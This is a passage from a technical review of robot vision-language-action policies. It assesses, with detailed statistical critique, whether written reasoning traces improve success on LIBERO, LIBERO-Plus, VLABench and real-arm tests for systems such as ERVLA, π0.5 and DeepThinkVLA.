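Replacing the policy's own reasoning with a perfect solver's improved its success. So the policy can use good reasoning, but its own seems to add little to what it had already worked out from the image. Imitation training may be partly responsible, since it rewards a policy for copying its labels whether or not the reasoning leads to success. Rewarding outcomes, as DeepThinkVLA does, is one way to change that.

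Training on traces may also matter less when a policy has plenty of robot data. On LIBERO, hybrid training that started from a general vision-language model raised success on the two hardest groups of tasks by nearly five points each. When Mazzaglia and colleagues started from a model already trained on many robots, hybrid training made no difference, though both versions succeeded about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. ERVLA, covered in the next section, is the largest test of the same idea.

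### A real arm with its trace switched on and off

Skipping the trace gave less favourable results on a real arm. Many moments in the Bridge V2 demonstrations had no reasoning label, so the original ECoT policy had accidentally learned to act without reasoning. Chen and colleagues could therefore run the policy with and without reasoning, apparently using the same weights. They compared it with OpenVLA and with a policy that learned traces first and then actions. The table converts their percentages into numbers of successful attempts.

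| Kind of task | Attempts | No traces in training | ECoT policy, trace off | Traces first, then actions | ECoT policy, trace on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| Familiar, but easy to confuse | 14 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Target on a raised platform | 12 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Left and right | 28 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 27 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| All | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 67 (60.4%) | 77 (69.4%) | 86 (77.5%) |

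The ECoT policy beat OpenVLA by 27 percentage points. Generating the reasoning trace at run time added 17 of those points, nearly three standard errors. Training on reasoning accounts for the other 10, a difference that could be chance. On LIBERO-90, by contrast, almost all of the gain came from training.

Part of the 17 points may be due to the policy's limited practice at acting directly. The policy that learned reasoning traces first never writes them at run time. It recovered 19 of the 27 points and ran about three times as fast, though it had a quarter more training steps than the others. The remaining 8-point deficit is again small enough to be due to chance.

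Writing the trace made no difference on tasks involving left and right, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the many demonstrations whose instructions use those words. In other tasks, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, such as the raised platform, when the trace was off. A box around the right object could plausibly prevent the first mistake, and a written reason to move higher could prevent the second. The difference was largest when the arm had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet. The policy succeeded in six of nine attempts with its trace and two without it, and the policy that had learned traces first never succeeded.

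But writing also helped on familiar tasks, producing six more successes in 30 attempts. All these groups are small.

Mazzaglia and colleagues also tested their policy on a real arm, after fine-tuning it on 320 demonstrations. Acting directly, it succeeded in 63% of about 50 attempts, compared with 41% for OpenVLA. The gain was 25 points on tasks with new objects or placements and 20 on familiar ones, but there were too few attempts to treat that as a real difference. Results varied widely between tasks: success at putting a mushroom in a brown bag rose from 0% to 100%, while success at putting a rubber duck in a green bowl fell from 40% to 20%. The researchers did not run the policy's thinking mode on the arm, so this experiment supports training on reasoning traces but can't show whether writing them out before acting would have improved success further.

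### Tasks with several steps

Putting a mushroom in a bag takes one grasp. Tidying a kitchen takes many, and the robot has to decide what to do next each time. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence that writes only a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it moves. Let x be the camera images and the robot's own position, g the overall instruction, s the subtask and a the action. The policy works in two steps:

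p(a, s | x, g) = p(s | x, g) × p(a | s, x)

The instruction g does not appear in the last term, so the part of π0.5 that chooses the action normally gets information about the task only from the subtask. In the driving models described earlier, the part that chooses the action receives all the inputs and does not have to use the trace.

The researchers tested three arrangements on four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The tasks were familiar, but the rooms were not in the training data. Each arrangement had about ten attempts per task and earned partial credit for the steps it completed.

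The full policy, which writes subtasks, scored highest. The same policy came second when the researchers skipped the subtask and gave the overall instruction straight to the part that controls motion. A policy that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from training, but that writing the subtask also helps. The motion part is built to work from short subtasks, so skipping them may lower the score partly because the input is less familiar.

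Their results do not show which tasks need the subtask most. According to the appendix, subtasks are critical in the dishes task, but that task is also less sensitive to how the robot chooses them.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is the clearest case against running without reasoning. Its policy writes out its next step and the motion that step needs, in phrases such as "left arm moves forward". Google tested it on real robots with this thinking on and off, using longer tasks such as sorting clothes by colour, and reports a "sizable improvement" in progress with thinking on. Google attributes this to replacing one hard translation, from a long instruction to motion, with two easier ones.

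In one example, a humanoid robot was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. Its next trace was an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A policy that sees the bottle's new position might use the left hand without writing a trace, so the example only illustrates the claim and doesn't test it. Google gives few details of how the policy learned to act with thinking off, and it did not test a version trained without traces. The comparison therefore supports writing traces at run time for this policy, but it can't show how much of the gain could come from better training instead.

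Writing out a step should help more when the policy has to work out the order of the steps itself or recover after something goes wrong. The number of steps probably isn't the deciding factor. Stacking a tower also takes several steps, and the hybrid policy handled the more complex simulated tasks equally well in both modes. Those tasks closely resembled its demonstrations, so it could memorize the order of the steps.

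Google also tested the thinking policy on eight long tasks that were harder still, some of which required a web search or a memory of how the scene had looked. With only its own short reasoning trace, the policy made at most 44% progress, but it often scored near 80% when a larger reasoning model gave it instructions. The larger model could also use tools, so better reasoning explains only part of the difference.

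### Indirect instructions

An instruction can also be hard because it doesn't name the object or the action. Zawalski and colleagues' tests included requests for "the object used for drinking" and for anything that was not yellow, and the group of tests with these requests showed the largest gain from full traces. But the policy in that experiment both trained on traces and wrote them at run time, and the later runs that compared writing the trace with skipping it used instructions that named their objects. It is therefore unknown how much writing the trace at run time helps with indirect requests.

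In a system called Hi Robot, a separate model turns a person's request into simple commands. Physical Intelligence reports that on a table-clearing test, Hi Robot followed instructions with 74% accuracy, compared with 36% for a policy that received the requests directly and 35% when GPT-4o gave the commands. In this test, adding a reasoning step helped only when the model doing the reasoning suited the robot.

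Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5, GPT-4 was the worst method for choosing subtasks, even though the researchers had given it a list of common ones. The full policy scored higher when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them, perhaps because its choices were closer to what its motion part had been trained on. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, replacing a general-purpose model with one trained for robotics cut planning failures from 25.5% to 9%. A general model may interpret an unusual request correctly and still give the robot a command it can't carry out.

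A policy that can act with or without written reasoning could write it out only for such requests. Mazzaglia and colleagues chose the mode once, at the start of each task, and left switching during a task for later work. In driving, SimLingo's gate showed that writing out reasoning only at the right moments can work better than always or never doing so.

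## ERVLA and robot benchmarks that change the scene

In June 2026, researchers from Xiaomi, Tsinghua University and several other institutions released ERVLA, a robot policy that learns from reasoning traces but doesn't write them when it acts. Chen and colleagues had tested the same idea on a small policy, while ERVLA learned from almost a million labelled robot recordings. In altered scenes, its success rate is 16 percentage points higher than that of a version trained without the reasoning labels, but only 1.4 points higher than that of π0.5.

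### LIBERO's familiar scenes

Developers usually test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm might have to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. In Object, it puts a named item such as alphabet soup in a basket. The Goal tasks all take place in one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. Developers train a policy on about 50 demonstrations of each task and then test it from 50 fixed starting states per task.

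Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists several between 97% and 98.6%, some from policies with no pretraining on robot data. These scores are weak evidence of how well a policy handles unfamiliar scenes because, according to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, and the objects' starting positions differ too little between training and testing for a person to notice.

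Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured how much positions differ in the Object suite. In six of its ten tasks, the target is in the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. Every test position is within 5 millimetres of one in the training demonstrations.

The researchers then moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres. To make sure the task was still possible, they kept only the positions at which a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. The policies π0.5 and X-VLA, which had both scored about 98% on the standard test, scored 89.5% and 22.1% at these positions. LIBERO scores can also stay high when further training damages a policy. On one task, fine-tuning cut π0.5's success at the new positions from 93.3% to 34.7%, while its standard score stayed at 100%.

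LIBERO tasks also require little reasoning. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) reports only moderate gains on them from its own reasoning method, and attributes this to LIBERO's explicit instructions and largely fixed order of steps.

### LIBERO-Plus and VLABench

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Each version changes one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on the original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version of OpenVLA, RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to it, and π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

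| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus overall | Arm pose | Camera | Image quality | Layout | Wording | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 38.7 | 10.4 | 49.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 31.2 | 55.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
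| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 46.2 | 1.8 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 |

Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their test policies could solve, which makes the benchmark harder. This filtering explains little of the fall in scores, because scores on the unfiltered tasks were similar.

Most of these changes require better perception and control rather than working out what to do. When the camera moves, for example, the policy still has to put the same soup in the same basket. Training on varied scenes can also make the changes familiar. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The recordings did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the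 fine-tuned policy succeeded only 30.3% of the time in tests that did.

The wording tests come closest to testing reasoning. One replaces "plate" with "flat surface used for holding food". The policies handled such changes fairly well, apparently because some of them barely used the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction on the Object suite, but much worse on the Long suite. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. The policy picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training, even when told to pick up the butter.

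Some policies do respond to the instruction but perform much worse when it contains extra text. Ide and colleagues found two that switched tasks when the instruction changed, yet adding two irrelevant words cut one policy's success rate by 76 points. This affects LIBERO-Plus scores because the benchmark's software adds stray settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 85% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the scores of two small policies by 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite, and changed the scores of eight others, including π0.5, by at most 8.2 points.

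*VLABench* (2024) introduces a benchmark whose tasks depend more on understanding the request and call for common sense, world knowledge and planning over many steps. The ERVLA researchers use five of its test tracks, which cover familiar tasks, new object categories, common sense, indirect instructions and new textures.

### VLA-Thinker's gain on LIBERO

In *VLA-Thinker*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write reasons and to request an enlarged view of part of the camera image when it needs more detail. They started from OpenVLA-OFT, trained it on traces from a larger model, and then used reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks. The policy's average success rate on LIBERO rose from 91.0% to 97.5%, with 4.0 points coming from training on traces and 2.5 from reinforcement learning.

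The baseline score was low because the researchers gave the policy only one camera. The usual version of OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, scores 97.1% without writing out any reasoning. Even Fei and colleagues' version without a wrist camera scores 95.3%, though they trained it differently. Much of the 6.5-point gain may therefore be due to the weak baseline.

A high LIBERO score is also weak evidence of good performance in altered scenes. RIPT-VLA matches VLA-Thinker's 97.5% on LIBERO but scores only 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT. VLA-Thinker may do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on LIBERO-Plus.

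Wang and colleagues tested VLA-Thinker on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots that varies clutter, lighting and backgrounds. It beat OpenVLA-OFT by 41 points on short tasks, 24 on medium ones and 18 on long ones. They write that the advantage grows with the length of the task, but in these figures it shrinks. The training scenes vary in the same ways, so this is not a test of unfamiliar conditions.

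### How ERVLA learns from traces

Most robot recordings have no reasoning labels, so several projects, including *VLA-Thinker*, needed new ones. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes the labels for ERVLA, which cover 978,743 recordings (2,592.5 hours) from five public collections. Nearly four-fifths of the recordings come from AgiBot World, which features two-armed robots.

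Several programs produce the labels:

- **Goal and plan.** A large vision-language model looks at selected images from the whole recording and writes the goal, the subtasks and a reason for each one.
- **Movement.** Software converts the arm's next few recorded positions into a phrase such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open".
- **Gripper position and point trajectory.** Software calculates where the gripper appears in the camera image now and at several future moments. The future points form the point trajectory.
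- **Bounding boxes.** An object detector draws boxes around the relevant objects.

As with many driving datasets, the labels use information from the future. To place the gripper in the image, the software uses the standard camera equation. If the gripper is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it, its horizontal position in pixels is

u = f × X / Z + c

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and c is the centre of the image. With a focal length of 600 pixels, an error of 2 centimetres at a distance of one metre moves the point by 12 pixels. The object detector causes a different problem, because its boxes can jump between nearly identical images. The policy then has to learn different answers for what is effectively the same scene. The researchers call the resulting damage "CoT contamination". To limit it, they label boxes in only some of the images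 and discard implausible positions.

ERVLA combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with a flow-matching action expert like Alpamayo-R1's. It applies reasoning dropout to half of the training examples.

ERVLA's designers also want the vision-language model to learn about motion directly. During training, this model proposes five candidate motions and estimates the error of each one. If dₙ is the average difference between candidate n and the demonstrated motion, then

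candidate loss = min(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄, d₅)

Only the closest candidate affects this loss, so the five can represent different ways of doing the task. The action expert has no access to the part of the network's internal state that produces the candidates. Otherwise it could copy from the candidates without learning to use the images, the instruction and the trace.

### Which parts of a trace help

Before building ERVLA, the researchers tested the parts of a trace on VLABench using a simpler policy that generates the trace and then the action tokens. Without a trace, this policy succeeded in 19.0% of attempts, or 25.2% with pretraining on the Bridge V2 recordings. The table shows how many percentage points each part added to or subtracted from these scores.

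| Parts of the trace | No pretraining (from 19.0%) | Pretraining with traces (from 25.2%) | Pretraining with traces and reasoning dropout (from 25.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Point trajectory | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
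| Bounding boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and point trajectory | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| Full trace | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

According to these figures, a reasoning trace helps when it describes the robot's next movement. Goals, plans and reasons come closest to reasoning in the ordinary sense, but they do not help on their own. A movement phrase is more like a meta-action in driving.

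The researchers blame noisy labels for the harm from gripper positions and boxes, which is consistent with reasoning dropout removing most of that harm. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the software calculates point trajectories in the same way as gripper positions, and the trajectories helped. The gripper's future path is probably more useful to the policy than its current position.

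However, the detailed scores behind this table are suspiciously regular. Without pretraining, adding the goal lowered the score on each of the five VLABench tracks by exactly 1.2 points, the point trajectory raised each score by exactly 4.8 points, and the full trace raised each by exactly 8.2. All the scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts per track. With that many attempts, chance alone would typically shift each change by about 2.5 points, so the changes should differ between tracks even if the true effect were the same on all five. The researchers do not explain the pattern, and it is a good reason not to rely on the exact sizes of the effects.

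In a second experiment from the same work, what appears to be the same policy scored 24.4% without traces and 28.2% with them, a gain of 3.8 points rather than 8.2. On the common-sense track, its score fell from 18.8% to 13.6% with traces. The experiment covered nine vision-language models. Full traces raised the average VLABench scores of seven by 2 to 12 points and lowered those of the two weakest by about 5 points. A model may need to be fairly capable to benefit from traces.

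### Adding more labelled data

The researchers then gave the simpler policy more recordings with reasoning labels, using reasoning dropout throughout. The table shows the average change in its success rate compared with no pretraining.

| Pretraining recordings | LIBERO | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge V2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| + Fractal | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| + MolmoAct | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| + DROID | −2.0 | −3.1 |

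With all four collections, the policy did worse than with no pretraining. The researchers attribute this to the policy generating its actions after its text, so that errors in the text carry over into the motion and more data with noisy labels adds more errors. ERVLA, whose action expert doesn't need a written trace, improved steadily as they added labelled data.

But the researchers do not report what happened when they added the same recordings without the labels. The collections contain different robots and cameras, which might have hurt this policy even without the labels. ERVLA also produces motion differently from this policy, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the text. A fairer test would run ERVLA with and without its trace, but the researchers don't report one.

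### Results in altered scenes

For the LIBERO-Plus test, the researchers fine-tuned ERVLA only on the original LIBERO tasks. The table compares its success rates with those of π0.5 and an ablation without reasoning labels.

| What changed | No reasoning labels | π0.5 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 68.6% | 71.7% | 77.2% |
| Arm pose | 43.2% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Wording | 72.6% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
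| Light | 82.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Background | 72.6% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Image quality | 76.4% | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| Layout | 68.8% | 87.5% | 86.4% |
| Overall, as published | 70.8% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

The ablation's published overall score of 70.8% does not quite match its scores on the four suites, which average 69.1%. For π0.5 and ERVLA, the overall score is the average of the four suite scores.

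Reasoning labels made the biggest difference, 32 points, when the arm started in a new pose, a change that doesn't call for thinking about the task. Perhaps describing movements in words taught the network how the arm's pose relates to the motion required. π0.5 also handles new poses well, so there are other ways to learn this.

The VLABench results are similar.

| Track | No reasoning labels | π0.5 | ERVLA |
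|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 52.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| New categories of object | 34.8% | 38.2% | 47.0% |
| Common sense | 38.8% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Indirect instructions | 44.2% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| New textures | 34.0% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Average | 40.9% | 48.1% | 53.2% |

The labels helped most on familiar tasks (17.1 points) and least on common sense (5.2 points). If they had taught the policy to reason about unfamiliar requests, they should have helped least on familiar tasks. The comparison with π0.5 fits the researchers' account better, since ERVLA's largest leads are on indirect instructions and new object categories.

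ERVLA's LIBERO-Plus score was the highest among the policies its researchers compared, but *ΔWAM* (2026) has since reported 87.8% for a policy without large-scale robot pretraining. Developers have also begun to design policies around this benchmark. According to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), the team behind VLANeXt, which scores 83.9%, tried many designs and chose the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus. As developers become more familiar with the seven kinds of change, a high score becomes weaker evidence of how a policy handles changes they have not thought of.

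### Why the two comparisons disagree

The ablation suggests that reasoning labels add 16 points on LIBERO-Plus, but ERVLA leads π0.5 by only 1.4. The two figures differ mainly because π0.5 is a separate model rather than ERVLA without reasoning. It learned from written subtasks, and its developers trained it on a large collection of their own robot data. Its score therefore shows that another good training method can do almost as well, and the 1.4-point lead doesn't measure how much reasoning labels help.

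In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5's design on LIBERO without its usual robot pretraining. It scored 69.0% on LIBERO-Plus, about 16 points below the usual version. ERVLA loses roughly as much without reasoning labels. Robot pretraining and reasoning labels may partly teach a policy the same things, in which case a policy with plenty of one would gain less from the other.

The ablation may also exaggerate the value of the reasoning labels. ERVLA's parts depend on one another, and its developers chose its design and settings for the full combination. Removing the five candidate motions but keeping the labels lowered the score even further, to 61.9%. If the two effects added up, removing both parts would lower the score by 41 points, but the researchers did not test this. The version without labels also did only slightly better than Lu and colleagues' version of π0.5,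 even though it should have had the same robot recordings as ERVLA. This suggests that it makes poor use of the recordings and is a weak baseline.

Differences in test settings can easily outweigh a 1.4-point lead of one developer's policy over another's. These differences include the stray text in LIBERO-Plus instructions and the number of actions a policy carries out before it observes the scene again. Ide and colleagues found that reducing this number from 50 to 10 raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 40.2% to 89.5%.

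Lu and colleagues' own experiment offers a cleaner estimate of what the labels add. They trained three versions of one policy on the same LIBERO demonstrations:

| Learns to write traces | Action expert sees the trace | LIBERO-Plus success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.6% |
| Yes | No | 72.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 73.5% |

Training on traces added 5.3 points even though the action expert never saw the text. Letting the expert see the trace added another 0.6, which is about one standard error for 10,030 tasks. This supports the ERVLA researchers' view that the benefit comes from training, but the gain is only about a third as large as in their ablation. Lu and colleagues used no robot pretraining, and the gain could be smaller with it, as it was for Mazzaglia and colleagues' hybrid policy.

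Skipping the trace also made Lu and colleagues' policy up to 3.4 times as fast. On tasks that require memory, such as counting button presses, the policy still has to write down what it has done, but it can do so while the arm is moving.

### One hundred attempts on a real arm

The researchers also fine-tuned ERVLA and π0.5 on about ten hours of real demonstrations and gave both the same 20 instructions to put objects in drawers or clear waste from a table. Each policy tried every instruction five times, for 25 attempts in each of four groups of instructions.

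| Kind of task | π0.5 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 96% |
| With distracting objects | 45% | 44% |
| Indirect instructions | 31% | 42% |
| Several steps | 35% | 38% |
| Average, as published | 53% | 55% |

With 25 attempts, each of these success rates should be a multiple of 4%, but only 96% and 44% are. According to the published table, the results are averaged over the two kinds of task, which might explain some of the others. For example, five successes in 15 drawer attempts and five in 10 clearing attempts would average to 42%. But averaging this way could not produce 31%, 96% or 44%. π0.5's four scores also average 52%, not 53%.

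Even if the percentages are right, the test is too small to show whether either policy is better. On indirect instructions, the 11-point gap is about three more successes in 25 attempts. Its standard error is about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 31% and 42% would take about 300 attempts per policy, by the formula used earlier for Alpamayo-R1's simulated scenes. The overall gap of two or three points could also be chance, since its standard error is about six points.

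Repeating five instructions also tests less than trying 25 different ones. The indirect instructions range from "This table is too messy" to a request to put the toy in the lower drawer, which hardly needs interpreting. Two of the five multi-step instructions are identical.

ERVLA did better on partial progress, which gives credit for steps such as opening the drawer or picking the right object. It scored 58 against 45 for π0.5 on indirect instructions, and 55 against 38 on tasks with several steps. These larger gaps are more encouraging, but the researchers do not report how much progress varied between attempts. They also left the version without reasoning labels out of the real-arm tests, so even a reliable lead over π0.5 would not show that the labels caused it.

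## DeepThinkVLA and tests that rewrite a robot's reasoning

ERVLA learns from reasoning traces but skips them when it acts. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead train a robot policy to write a short trace before every burst of movement. They argue that this helps only under two conditions: the policy must generate motion differently from text, and it must practise tasks and be rewarded for completing them, rather than only imitate example traces. Their experiments give reasonable support to the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, since the practice helped about as much when the researchers hid the trace.

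DeepThinkVLA's reasoning trace is ordinary text, so other researchers could replace it and see what the arm did. The arm's success depended heavily on the text's content, and this dependence was much clearer than in the driving models described earlier.

### What the policy writes

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters and starts from π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that generates actions as tokens. Before each block of ten actions, it writes where the relevant objects are and what to do next, for example that the stove is on the right and its knob needs turning.

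To make the training traces, Yin and colleagues picked out the moments in each demonstration when the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model received the images from these moments in order and wrote up to 50 words about each. A smaller model, fine-tuned on these descriptions, then labelled the images in between. The large model could use later images when describing earlier ones, as with most of the datasets in earlier sections.

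The researchers also checked 1,000 traces from the finished policy. Nearly all named a relevant object, a location and an action, but only 38% had a phrase explicitly linking the goal or the scene to the next step. Most traces are therefore closer to π0.5's written subtasks than to an extended argument.

Most of the tests below use LIBERO, whose scenes barely differ from the training demonstrations.

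### Text one token at a time, motion all at once

DeepThinkVLA writes its reasoning trace with causal attention, as language models do, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. It then switches to bidirectional attention for the motion, which lets every token in a block draw on every other, so the network can fill in the whole block in one pass.

Let x be the policy's input, c the trace, and a₁ to aₙ the numbers that make up the motion. A policy that generates motion like text chooses them in sequence:

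p(a | c, x) = p(a₁ | c, x) × p(a₂ | a₁, c, x) × … × p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, c, x)

DeepThinkVLA chooses them together:

p(a | c, x) = p(a₁ | c, x) × p(a₂ | c, x) × … × p(aₙ | c, x)

Here n is 70, because each of the ten actions has six numbers for the gripper's movement and rotation and one for opening or closing it. In the sequential version, a mistake in an early number can cause mistakes in later ones, and each token needs its own pass through the network. Yin and colleagues also argue that a single decoder that has to learn both fluent text and precise motion will be worse at motion.

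The table gives average success rates on LIBERO after imitation training only.

| How the policy generates motion | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, like text (π0-FAST) | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| All at once (DeepThinkVLA) | 92.7% | 96.8% |

Traces lowered the success rate by 4.2 points with the shared decoder and raised it by 4.1 with the new one, so the new decoder seems to make traces helpful. Yin and colleagues emphasise the 15.5-point gap between the two policies that write traces, but changing the decoder raised the success rate by 7.2 points even without traces.

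Almost all of the 4.2-point loss comes from the Goal suite, one of four in LIBERO, where success fell from 88.6% to 74.6%. Success on each of the other three suites changed by less than three points. A shared decoder also does not always make traces harmful. The Embodied Chain-of-Thought policy generates its trace and action tokens in one sequence, yet did much better than a policy without traces. Separate decoding may therefore be helpful but not necessary, although Yin and colleagues claim it is necessary.

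Adding reasoning traces to π0-FAST made each decision take four times as long. DeepThinkVLA, which also generates a trace, takes only 1.4 times as long as the original π0-FAST. It spends nearly all of that time generating the trace, and runs eight times as fast without it.

In the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 79.0% of attempts and π0-FAST in 61.6%. The two policies differ in both their decoders and their use of reasoning traces. Yin and colleagues give no LIBERO-Plus result for the new decoder without traces, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from reasoning. On a real two-armed robot, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 27 of 60 attempts, with no other policy for comparison.

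### Rewarding completed tasks

To make the policy use its traces and not just imitate them, Yin and colleagues add reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward that ignores what the trace says:

reward = w₁ × (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if the trace has the right format, otherwise 0)

As in Alpamayo-R1's training, the algorithm compares a group of attempts at each task:

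advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that one of four attempts succeeds and all four have the right format. The format reward is the same for all four, so it can be left out. With w₁ set to 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes everything in the successful attempt more likely and everything in the failures less likely.

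The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. An attempt of 300 steps contains 30 traces and 2,100 motion numbers, and the algorithm cannot separate those that led to the success from the rest. Over many attempts, training should favor useful text if that text affects the outcome. But the policy can also increase its reward by improving its motions without changing its reasoning.

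On standard LIBERO, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate only from 96.8% to 97.0%. An earlier version of the paper attributed part of the improvement on LIBERO-Plus to this training, but the latest version reports 79.0% before it and 79.1% after. Success rose more on the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, from 52.5% to 59.3%. Long tasks there gained 3.5 points, compared with 7.5 for short tasks and 9.5 for medium ones, although we would expect long tasks to gain the most if better planning were the reason.

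### Limiting the arm's joints

Yin and colleagues support their second condition mainly with a test in which the task stays the same but the arm has to move differently. They call the change "Joint-Limit dynamics", which suggests that they restricted how far some of the arm's joints could turn. They do not say which joints or by how much, so it is hard to judge how severe the change was.

LIBERO uses a simulated Franka Panda arm (*LeanWAM*, 2026). The policy specifies how the gripper should move, and a controller works out the joint movements. When a joint reaches its limit, a familiar command can therefore produce an unfamiliar movement, and the policy has to find another way to reach the same object. So the test measures out-of-distribution control more than understanding of an unfamiliar scene.

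"Hidden" in the table means that the researchers replaced the trace with placeholders and left the policy's weights unchanged.

| Policy | Trace at run time | Standard | Joints limited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Hidden | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reinforcement learning | Written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
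| DeepThinkVLA, with reinforcement learning | Hidden | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

The policy that learned reasoning only by imitation lost 32.0 points, about the same as the 31.6 lost by the policy without reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it lost 24.4 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation produced "fake reasoning" and that rewarding success turned the reasoning trace into a working plan.

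However, equal drops are weak evidence that the reasoning was fake. When the robot's joints were limited, the imitation-trained policy still succeeded 11 points more often than π0-FAST, and it lost a smaller share of its original success rate (33% against 37%). The two policies also generate motion differently, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

### Does the reward repair the reasoning?

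When the arm's joints were limited, hiding the trace lowered the score by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after it. Assuming the usual 2,000 attempts per score, each difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both are probably real and the trace does help in this test. But it helped about as much when the policy had only imitated example traces, so reinforcement learning doesn't appear to have turned an unused trace into a useful one.

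Reinforcement learning raised success by 7.8 points when the policy wrote its trace and by 8.3 when the researchers hid it, so most of the gain evidently does not depend on what the policy writes at run time. A simpler explanation is that, during practice, the policy encountered situations missing from the demonstrations and learned the movements needed to recover.

This still doesn't establish that a policy without reasoning would gain as much. The policy with the hidden trace had learned from traces throughout its training, and the rewards may have improved internal representations it had formed from those traces. Settling the question would require training a policy with the same decoder and the same reinforcement learning but no traces at any stage, then testing it with limited joints.

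Yin and colleagues trained this policy but report its results only on standard LIBERO, not with limited joints. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on standard LIBERO from 92.7% to 93.8%, a larger gain than the 0.2 points for the policy with traces, though it also had more room to improve. A gain of about eight points with limited joints would mean that the rewards help with or without reasoning, while a much smaller gain would support Yin and colleagues.

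Such rewards can also help policies that write no reasoning. Yin and colleagues cite VLA-RL, which improved OpenVLA's success on LIBERO by about 4.5 points. Their own comparison shows only that, after the same reinforcement learning, the policy with reasoning traces did 3.2 points better on standard LIBERO than the policy without them.

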